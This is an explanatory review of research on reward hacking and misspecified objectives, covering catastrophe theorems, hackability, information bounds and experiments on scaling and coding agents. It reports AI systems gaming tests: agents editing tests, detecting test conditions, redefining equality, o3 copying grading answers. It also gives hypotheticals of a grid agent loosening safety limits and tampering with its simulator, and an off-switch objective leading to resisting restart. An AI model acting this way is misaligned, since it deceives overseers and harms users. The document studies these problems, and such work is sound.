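An *optimiser* is any rule that applies optimisation pressure, as defined in the first section. In the limit, the expected U must also approach its highest value, which follows automatically when scores are bounded.

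An objective U is *catastrophic* for V if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected V falls to the value of the worst state as pressure rises. U is η-catastrophic if the expected V ends at or below some level η. "Catastrophic" is relative to the states in the model. For example, if a lock prevents collisions at a junction, the worst state is a delayed train, and an objective that prefers the delay would count as catastrophic.

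U may instead rise with every attribute that V does, but trade them off at different rates. Cross and colleagues prove that, among such objectives, an η-catastrophic one exists exactly when some state on the *Pareto frontier* is worth η or less. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Their example is a system that runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At one end of its frontier, the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody, and some objective that always rewards increases in both attributes leads to that state.

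The recommendation example has such states too. Putting everything into ad revenue gives (10, 0, 0, 0), which is on the frontier and worth only 10. So an objective that rewards all four attributes can lead to a worse outcome than one that ignores two of them.

However, the system gets there only if the exchange rates are badly wrong. If U is a weighted sum that counts ad revenue 1.1 times as much as each of the other attributes, the system ends at V = 19.98, almost the best possible. If U counts ad revenue double, V is 18.9. V drops to 10.3 only when ad revenue gets a hundred times its proper weight. The theorem requires U to rise with each attribute but doesn't limit how far U's rates may differ from V's, so it doesn't show that a small error in the rates is dangerous.

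Neth's two-attribute example suggests that including an attribute at almost any weight is much better than omitting it. If U = x + 0.01y, which gives beauty a hundredth of its proper weight, and y has no floor, the system stops at y = −2.3, where V is about 2. With y omitted, V would have fallen forever. The system stops because each further cut in y frees fewer resources, so eventually even a tiny weight on y means the next cut would lower U. A V of 2 is still poor when 6.6 was possible, and each tenfold reduction in the weight lowers V by about another 3.3.

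Cross and colleagues also found that an objective of this kind can be fully catastrophic only if the worst possible state lies on the frontier, which they call possible but "not terribly natural". An objective that rewards everything people value at least doesn't waste resources.

### One misjudged state

The railway junction has a different kind of error, where U is exactly right about most states and wrong about a few. Scores run from 0 to 1. Developers train the system until U differs from V on at most a fraction β of states, and release it. How small must β be to rule out a catastrophic objective?

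If V gives no state a perfect 1, β must be below one divided by the number of states, which allows no errors at all. Cross and colleagues prove this by copying V and changing the worst state's score to 1. The copy is wrong about only that state, which is now its unique optimum.

If some states are perfect, a single error no longer guarantees catastrophe, because the scale stops at 1 and the worst state can only tie with them. Catastrophe is then guaranteed only if U also underrates every perfect state (provided that V takes at least three different values). The table shows both cases. The second is a variation in which the best setting of the junction is perfect.

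| Setting | V | U with one error | V with a perfect setting | U with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Perfect states add less protection than they seem to. With only one error in the second case, U would rank a smooth journey and a collision equally, so the system might choose either. No railway operator would accept that risk, even though it doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophe.

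Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a single misjudged setting becomes a smaller share of the total. To rule out a catastrophic objective, developers would have to keep the error rate below the figure in the third column.

| Switches | Settings | One setting as a share of all | Random tests for a 95% chance of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 3,100 |
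| 20 | 1 million | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 30 | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Every row allows zero errors, but a fatally flawed objective can look better in a test as the number of possible outcomes grows. With two switches it is wrong a quarter of the time, and with thirty it passes almost any test that relies on random sampling. The same growth in outcomes is the reason for the finding in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a safe objective for a highly capable system may take an astronomical amount of information to specify.

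Many quantities in the world vary continuously. Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic objectives remain possible even when objectives must be continuous, and so can't jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring states. They describe a state by n numbers between 0 and 1, and require both U and V to be continuous and to use the full scale. Developers may require U to be within any tolerance of V on any share of states short of all of them, such as within 0.01 on 99.99% of states. There is always a catastrophic objective that meets this requirement.

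The construction again starts from a copy of V. It trims the top and bottom of the copy slightly, so that no ordinary state scores 1, and then adds a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. It also adds a narrow dip to 0 elsewhere, to keep the full scale in use. The trimming stays within the tolerance, and although the spike exceeds it, the spike can be as narrow as the test requires.

In a world with many dimensions, the spike doesn't even need to be thin. Suppose ten numbers describe a state, and the spike extends 0.1 in every direction from the worst state. It then occupies less than three ten-billionths of the space. Testing the worst state doesn't help much either, because an objective with a spike right beside that state is nearly as bad.

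### Accuracy on average and accuracy everywhere

These results depend on measuring misalignment by the share of states that U scores wrongly. A different measure gives a much more reassuring answer. Let a be the option with the highest V and b the option with the highest U, which is the one the system picks. Since U(b) is at least as large as U(a),

V(a) − V(b) ≤ [V(a) − U(a)] + [U(b) − V(b)].

The loss is therefore no greater than the amount by which U underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If U is never wrong by more than 0.05, optimising it loses at most 0.1, however many options there are and however hard the system optimises. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a slightly more general bound, in which it is enough for U not to underrate some near-best option by much. Overrating is the greater danger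 because the system may pick the one option that U badly overrates.

This also explains why the floors matter so much. In Neth's example, U leaves out y, so U and V differ by the size of y. While y can only vary between 0 and about 4, the omission makes U wrong by at most about 4 for any action. Once the larger action space lets y fall to −100, the same omission can make U wrong by 100.

It is hard to establish that U is accurate everywhere. Developers can estimate its average accuracy from a sample of states, but the sample doesn't show how wrong U is on the states they didn't test. When an upgrade gives the system new options, a guarantee that covered every earlier option has to cover the new ones too.

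### From possible to likely

The theorems about misjudged states show that a disastrous near-copy of V exists, but not that training would produce it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the objective with the spike "not particularly natural". They expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to serve people well.

Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, and "V, except that the worst possible state is perfect" is more complicated than V, so training is less likely to produce it. A system that learns to run a junction would probably not learn a separate score for each of a billion settings. It might learn a rule such as "never send two trains onto the same track", which gets a huge number of settings right at once. A faulty rule would get many settings wrong at once, so testers would be more likely to notice. But Cross and colleagues add that no general theorem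 follows from simplicity alone, since how simple a function is depends on the language that describes it. One would need to know which functions count as simple for a particular training process.

The theorems also assume that the error falls on the very worst state, which is more than a real disaster requires. Suppose instead that errors fall on settings at random, each misjudged setting gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the best setting is worth 0.9. With ten switches and one error, the chance that the worst setting scores highest is only about 1 in 10,000. The chance that some misjudged setting scores highest is about 10%, and the system then picks an effectively random setting. That chance rises to about 65% if U misjudges 1% of the 1,024 settings. With twenty switches and the same error rate, a misjudged setting is practically certain to score highest.

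If most settings of a large junction cause a collision, a random setting is likely to cause one, so under this assumption about errors, harm is likely even without a carefully placed spike. The assumption is strong because it makes errors both independent and large. The bound above excludes large errors, and a learned rule would make errors far from independent. These models can't show how trained systems err, so that question needs experiments.

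The models also leave out people's responses. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work by Cross and colleagues, covers alignment techniques that developers apply only once, before release. Developers who can update the objective as problems appear are in a better position than the theorems suggest.

### How rare safe simplifications are

Perhaps U doesn't need to match V's scores, as long as raising U never lowers V. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a pair of objectives *unhackable*. A pair is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise U and lower V.

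They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If U rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no plan scores higher than another on U but lower on V. If U rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on U than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but lower on V. Roughly, omissions are safe if the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing included.

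Whether an objective is safe therefore depends on what the robot can do. Suppose that U rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, and the owner then gives the robot access to a garage, also worth 1 to clean. U was unhackable with three rooms, but the garage makes it hackable, because U now scores a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean kitchen and garage, worth 2 together.

Randomised policies have the same effect without any new rooms. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is better for the owner than cleaning only the attic (1.5 versus 1), but worse on U (0.5 versus 1).

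Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a system may choose any policy, including a randomised one, then U is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as V does, or if one of the two is indifferent between all policies. The proof relies on a policy's expected score being a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. This makes U and V like two slopes over the same ground. Unless their contour lines coincide, someone standing away from the edges can always find a direction that goes up one slope and down the other. Restricting the system to policies that score almost as high as possible doesn't help, because there is still room to move in every direction.

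If the list of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always an unhackable objective that differs from V without being useless, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. One can find such an objective by altering V gradually until two policies that used to differ in value first become tied. This works because a finite list has gaps between its policies, and the objective can change within those gaps without reversing any ranking.

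Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the definition is very strict. It counts every reversal, however small, including those that no optimiser would ever come across. It would also count a policy that solves climate change but neglects the dishes as evidence against a dishwashing objective. Hackability is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, the robot with the garage has a hackable objective, but if it optimises U fully, it cleans the attic and the bedroom, and its owner is better off than with no robot.

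The result rules out a guarantee for nearly every imperfect objective, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect from any particular one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must either prevent reward hacking, by restricting the set of policies or controlling how hard the system optimises (as quantilizers are meant to do), or avoid optimising a reward at all.

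## How much an objective must specify as outcomes multiply

The cleaning robot's objective was incomplete but safe while there were only three rooms, so designers don't always have to convey V exactly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove a lower bound on how many bits of information designers must convey, where one bit is the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry. They argue that the bound is astronomically high for a very capable system. But it depends on how rare safe outcomes are and on how much one outcome reveals about another, and nobody has measured either.

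### Two reference values

The *contemporary value*, C, is the best expected V a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or V. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so people keep what they already had.

The *primordial value*, P, is the best expected V that results when an extremely capable system optimises an objective unrelated to V. Suppose the robot is superintelligent and an untrained network scores the images from its camera. The robot would do everything it could to produce the images that happened to score highest, and the world in those images might look nothing like ours.

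V runs from −1 to 1, and the paper assumes that P is close to zero and C is well above it. A safety threshold, T, lies between them. A catastrophe is a result below T, which means doing worse than an uninformed policy by a chosen margin.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. C is the value of running the grid as people do now. An agent that acted at random would cause minor disruptions at worst, because it takes skill to write a change that the engineers would accept. Suppose instead that a superintelligent agent gets a higher U for fewer outages and for code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to make outages rarer and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is then at serious risk of a catastrophic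 blackout.

### The theorem

Designers don't know in advance exactly what a system will be able to bring about. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable system trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments that the designers think possible. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 is that if the system's expected V is at least T, then

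I(V; U) ≥ D(T ‖ P + σ/2) / a,

where D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

I(V; U) is the *mutual information* between V and U, or the number of bits that U carries about V. Designers need at least that many bits to convey V in a fixed-length message. D measures how much information it takes to raise a probability from y to x. σ is the standard deviation of V when the system optimises the unrelated objective, and the theorem adds half of σ to P to allow for outcomes with a negative V.

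The paper proves a simple case first. Suppose that every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0), that each is safe with probability 1/1,024, and that each is attainable with probability 1/1,000, all independently. These numbers are made up. The argument then runs:

1. Deal the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups. Draw one group at random, and let its outcomes be the attainable ones. This gives every outcome the same odds as before.
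2. The designers fix U before the draw. Each group has one outcome that ranks highest on U, and the system will choose it if that group comes up.
3. For an expected V of 0.5, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in half the groups on average.
4. If U carried no information about V, the top-ranked outcome would be safe in only one group in 1,024. Raising that to one in two takes at least D(1/2 ‖ 1/1,024), which is 4 bits per group.
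5. Information about one group is no help with another, because the outcomes are independent. The total is therefore at least 4,000 bits. Concentrating on some groups and neglecting others doesn't reduce it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare the objective to a contingency plan. Any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designers need to describe a long list of alternatives, roughly 1/a of them.

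The simple case also assumes that a policy picked blindly has a better than 1 in 1,024 chance of leading to a safe outcome. This assumption represents a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves, where doing little is safer than optimising hard for the wrong objective.

### How many bits

The table applies the theorem with T = 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million.

| P + σ/2 | Bits per alternative | Total bits | As a file |
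|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 million | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a million | 9 | 9 million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 2^−1,000 | 499 | 499 million | 62 megabytes |
| 2^−8,000,000,000,000 | 4 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes |

The first total, 2.3 million bits, is small. Suppose the designers get their information from people who choose the better of two outcomes, which supplies at most one bit per choice. At ten seconds per choice, 2.3 million choices would take one person about three working years. Even 499 million would take only about 700 working years, which a large company could afford. But a low bound doesn't guarantee safety, because designers can supply that many bits and still end up with a bad objective.

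The pessimistic conclusion holds only in a case like the last row. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and the paper suggests that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan with millions or billions of such outcomes would then be infeasible.

Safe outcomes may well be extremely rare among all possible ones. Marklund and colleagues' *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* illustrates this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A world of a billion cells and 440 kinds of block has 440^1,000,000,000 possible states, and hardly any contain a building that somebody would want. A particular arrangement of 114 blocks in a given place appears in about one in 2^1,000 random states. The odds are better than that because people would be happy with many different buildings in many places, but they are worse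 for a city, which needs far more than 114 blocks.

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues replace P with the lower reference value described in the first section, computed for the simplest random course of events that is independent of V. They drop P because it depends on what a system with an unrelated goal would actually achieve in the environment, which is hard to establish. They grade a catastrophe by the share of the gap between the no-agent value and the new reference value that it destroys. In their grid example, the no-agent value is about 7.8 and the new reference value is 0, so a result of 3.9 destroys half the gap. This definition is clearer, but they don't prove a version of Theorem 1 for it.

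### How much one outcome reveals about another

Theorem 1 assumes that knowing V for one outcome gives no information about V for any other. Under this assumption, a system that knew a blackout on Monday was bad would have no reason to think a blackout on Tuesday was bad too. Real values are not independent in this way, and the paper calls the assumption a limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known classes, with the same *V* throughout each class and independent values across classes. The bound keeps its form, but *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable class. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this hardly helps, because a class is no more attainable than a single outcome if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in the class are all attainable in the same circumstances.

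That condition fails where generalisation should help most. Suppose each outcome's record includes whether it rained on each of 20 days, with a 50% chance of rain each day, and the system controls everything else. The system can produce a given record only if the weather matches on all 20 days, so the attainability, a, is about one in a million. But if rain makes no difference to V, all million versions of the record belong in one class, and one of them is always attainable. This raises a to 1 and lowers the bound in the first row of the table from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

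Real cases lie in between, because some surprises change which outcomes are good. A power cut that is acceptable on most days could kill people when a hospital's backup generator is broken. How fast the bound grows depends on how many such surprises there are and on whether they matter separately or in combination.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, suggest slower growth for systems that use tools. They take it as an axiom that each tool adds at least one thing to check, and that some fraction of the pairs of tools add another. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A testing budget that covered everything at 10 tools and then grew in proportion to the number of tools would cover only 11% at 100 tools. They concede that the problem is milder when qualities go together, as when careful reasoning improves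 both accuracy and coherence. They predict that giving the same model more tools will worsen whatever its evaluators don't check, but they ran no experiment.

### Where new options enter

Under Theorem 1's assumptions, new options alone can lower the bound on the bits required but cannot raise it. An extra policy can only make an outcome easier to attain, so a rises or stays the same, and the bound falls when a rises. Uncertainty about what will be attainable makes the contingency plan long.

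The number of options matters because the theorem also assumes that what a system can attain is unrelated to what people value. This is false for a weak system. Nearly everything it could bring about leaves the air breathable and the hospitals standing, so its attainable outcomes are much better than outcomes drawn at random. The present world suits people partly because they have arranged it that way and partly, Marklund and colleagues add, because they evolved to want what it already contained, such as oxygen. These reasons would no longer protect people from a system that could remake the atmosphere. The theorem therefore describes systems with so many possible actions that the existing state of the world hardly limits the result. It doesn't show how quickly a system reaches that point.

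Some short objectives look safe even when there are many possible outcomes. For example, designers could reward a system only for switching itself off, which would leave people with roughly the contemporary value. Even this objective needs care, because the surest way for the system to stay off might be to stop anyone from switching it on again. Theorem 1 rules out such short objectives because it assumes that V has no pattern that a short description could capture.

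The designers in the theorem must also fix U before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. In the simple case above, designers who could wait for the draw would need information about only one group, so the bound would fall from 4,000 bits to 4. The paper therefore recommends that systems keep learning what people want by taking feedback, asking about outcomes they are unsure of, and observing their surroundings. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, warn that this does not fully solve the problem, because continual training on human feedback can amount to maximising people's approval over the long term, which is also an imperfect objective.

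The theorem applies to a system that knows its environment completely and finds the best possible policy for U. The paper also proves that a sufficiently constrained optimiser can beat the contemporary value with very little information about V. It leaves open whether systems that developers train and then freeze behave as if they were optimising outcomes.

Real systems also plan with an inaccurate model of the world, which can mislead them even if U equals V. Suppose a system can choose from a continuous range of policies, and two models of the world rank those policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the two models will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of them treats all the policies as equal. So a perfect objective doesn't guarantee that the system will prefer the better of two policies.

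### Why patches run out

Engineers who noticed the agent loosening the grid's sensor limits could penalise it for doing so. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when plan X scores highest on U and the designers add a penalty for X, the new top-scoring plan is often X′, the plan most like X that escapes the penalty. In its example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When its programmers deduct 100 points for that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise the other prohibited drugs, it starts planning research into a new one. When they penalise giving people drugs by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade them to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty,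 it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes clever enough to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates.

Each patch worked for the options the AI had at the time. The simple case of Theorem 1 gives a rough estimate of how many patches are needed. If one outcome in 100 is safe and U carries no information about which, designers who rule out the system's top-ranked outcome each time it is unsafe will need 99 patches on average before the system selects a safe one. If an upgrade then replaces the attainable outcomes with a different set, they have to start again.

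Patching can work when a programmer can check every option. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who wants to keep a program out of the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent. Chess has too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to patch its criterion for a good position. Arbital predicts problems when the system searches for whatever achieves a goal, the range of options is too rich to check, and the system has no exact definition of what people value.

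The theorems of Skalse and colleagues support the same conclusion. A useful unhackable objective other than V can exist when the policies are limited to a finite list, but not when any policy can be chosen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the result for finite lists by adding a condition, which is roughly that the policies can't all be blends of the same two patterns of behaviour.

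Something similar happened in a real naval wargame competition, according to Douglas Lenat, who used his program Eurisko to design fleets for it. A comment on the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes his account. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules so that swapping took longer, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new fleet design included a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet.

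The post itself suggests that patches are better used as examples. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and each time its owner forbids breaking vases of that colour. A robot that learned the general rule would stop breaking vases of any colour. Theorem 1 rules out this kind of generalisation, but machine learning is often good at it, partly because "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than a list of colours. However, the simplest rule isn't always the intended one. As another commenter points out, if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of everything it has seen.

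According to Wang and Huang, researchers have mostly treated reward hacking as an engineering problem. They find a bad behaviour, patch the reward model and repeat, and new forms of gaming tend to follow each fix. This resembles building a system to maximise something and then adding a list of exceptions, which one critic on Arbital doubts any reasonable developer would do, since the approach looks doomed. Arbital itself advises reversing the default, so that a system uses only the kinds of strategy that people have approved.

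### What a model of extinction would have to contain

In Theorem 1, a catastrophe is just a low number, and the model doesn't represent anyone dying. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would need to help evaluate a stronger claim, that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will cause human extinction. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true. The claim concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so someone could accept it and still think real systems will never get close to that limit.

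Their method is to take an argument apart and ask what a model must include to test each step. Suppose somebody argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument, however accurate the rest of it is. The same approach to the argument for extinction gives four requirements:

- The things people care about must not be basic parts of the model. If one of the system's actions is simply labelled "harm", the model assumes away the difficulty of defining harm.
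- The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, since the argument is that it would use the world as raw material.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The system must have some way around restrictions. It might work through people or other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are physically part of its world, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

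The modellers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. If they want proofs, experts must be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is near-optimal.

Theorem 1 meets the requirement for proofs but few of the other requirements. It treats V as just a number attached to each outcome, and its world has no parts to dismantle. It is relevant to the premise that people will specify their values imperfectly, but we can't use it to test whether a system with such an objective would dismantle the world, or whether restrictions would stop it. The real world does contain everything the argument mentions, but it is far too complicated to solve.

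Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to be informative will also be too complex for rigorous analysis. Experiments might not be a substitute, since they could require building the systems whose safety is in doubt. Extinction from AI might then be a real danger that existing scientific methods cannot detect. They suggest splitting the question into independent parts that are each simple enough to study.

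## Experiments that give systems more capability or finer actions

The most direct test of the argument would give a system more options, keep its objective the same, and measure V. Few experiments do exactly that. Most change something related, such as the size of the model, the length of its training, or the number of answers it chooses from. Older experiments used simulations and reward models, while many newer ones use coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. For a coding agent, U is usually whether the code passes a set of tests, and V is whether the code does what the user asked.

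### Nine flawed objectives

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed objectives and trained agents on each one with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn a higher score. They measured V separately. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

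| Simulation | What V rewards | Flaw in U | V as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Same | Replaces commute time with average speed | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a junction | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Health, the economy, low political cost | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
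| COVID | Same | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Points, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost to the patient | Scores health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

V fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some model size. In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a slip road. U rewarded a high average speed, while V rewarded short commutes. Small models learned to merge their cars with little disturbance to the traffic. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down, which raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars went nowhere. The small models could physically have stopped their cars too, so the larger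 models gained this option only in the sense that they could find it.

The other failures were milder. In the COVID simulation, larger models imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which was good for health and the economy but politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, they gave more insulin, which lowered the patient's risk but cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. This counts as a failure only if V is cost, and many patients would choose a different V.

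The "pacifist" Riverraid agent did not go wrong in this way. Its objective rewarded staying alive and firing as little as possible, while V was the ordinary game score. Larger models steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so V rose too. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

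In one test, Pan and colleagues changed the action space itself. An agent's action in the traffic simulation is how hard its car accelerates, and they rounded that number to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, so a smaller step gave the agent finer control. With the model's size fixed, finer control left U roughly the same and lowered V. This supports the claim that more options can make things worse, but it doesn't fit the usual explanation, illustrated by the smile example, that the agent picks the new option because its U is far higher. Here U hardly changed, so the agent seems to have moved to a policy with similar U and much lower V. The result also comes from a single test in one simulation.

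The researchers also made COVID testing more frequent, which gave the agent better information. U stayed about the same and V fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer on the objective that underweighted smooth movement, and V first rose and then fell. Using larger models with that objective had not lowered V, so an objective can look safe as one kind of capability grows and still fail when another kind grows.

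One way to judge whether the original errors were small is the correlation between U and V, which Pan and colleagues measured across 30 runs of the same agent. It was positive for most of the objectives, including some for which V later fell. However, the highly correlated pairs caused no trouble, and the negatively correlated ones caused the most. The experiment's best-known result, the junction example with its stopped cars, is poor evidence about small misalignments because it was the one flawed objective with a negative correlation.

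The sudden falls are harder to dismiss because they were hard to predict from the results of smaller models. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested three versions of the method on five tasks. Each version did well on some tasks but performed close to or worse than chance on at least one.

### Selecting harder against a reward model

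In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied selection by a reward model, which is the setting of the theorems about choosing from more options. Human judgements of enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and took its score as V. They then trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels and took the score from one of these as U.

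They applied pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, and the other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. To describe both on one scale, they used KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling it follows directly from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Their formulas use the square root of this number, d, as the distance.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Distance (d) |
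|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Because distance grows so slowly with n, even choosing from 60,000 answers stays fairly close to the original model. In both cases V rose and then fell. With V set to zero for the original model, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

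Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, V peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if V peaked at n = 100, the gain would be gone at about n = 5 million. In the second formula, V returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

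Larger reward models delayed the decline. As their size rose from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β shrank smoothly, so V peaked later and higher. More training data also helped. Gao and colleagues measured the original error by how well a reward model predicted verdicts it had not seen. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on this test were equally robust to selection, whether the accuracy came from size or from data. By this measure, a smaller error allowed more optimisation before V declined.

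Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not make things worse. V peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between U and V was nearly identical. The larger model gave better answers to begin with, so it gained less from selection. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but in this experiment the damage came from the strength of selection, not the ability of the model that wrote the answers.

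Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, since V would then keep rising with U. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection favours answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Their setup probably understates the problem in one respect, because human judgements are an imperfect guide to what people want and the gold model leaves out that error.

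The same decline appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for V, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop the decline.

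### The same models with different options

Work on coding agents comes closer to testing the action space, because researchers can remove a file or a permission without changing the model. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected value, so a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passes must have broken the instructions, which Zhong and colleagues count as cheating.

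U and V differ here by only one line in a test file, yet GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks adapted from real software projects, compared with 3% of the short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected when it was being tested and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Zhong and colleagues then changed what the agents could do. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but only stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped a lot with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated that way, and less with models that used other methods. Agents with more tools cheated more on the software projects. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised average cheating from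 33% to 38%, and honest success from 80% to 83%.

These effects are in the direction the argument predicts, but instructions could matter more than options. On the short problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%, but giving agents there the option to stop and ask for human help cut it from 54% to 9%. Adding options does not always increase harm, since a new option may be better by V than the ones the system was using.

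*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on tasks that, unlike impossible tasks, had an honest solution. One task was to find certain records in a large log file, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data that the task had not mentioned and copied the answers in two steps. When the folder was absent, o3 solved the task properly.

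Thaman tried four ways of closing off such shortcuts, with the same models and tasks.

| Change | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Remove access to unneeded files | 4.1% |
| Grade strictly and protect the grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Honest success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that available options affect behaviour when the model stays the same. Part of the result is automatic, because the models can't copy answers from a missing folder. The lower rate shows that the environment had become safer, but not whether the models would take a new shortcut if they found one.

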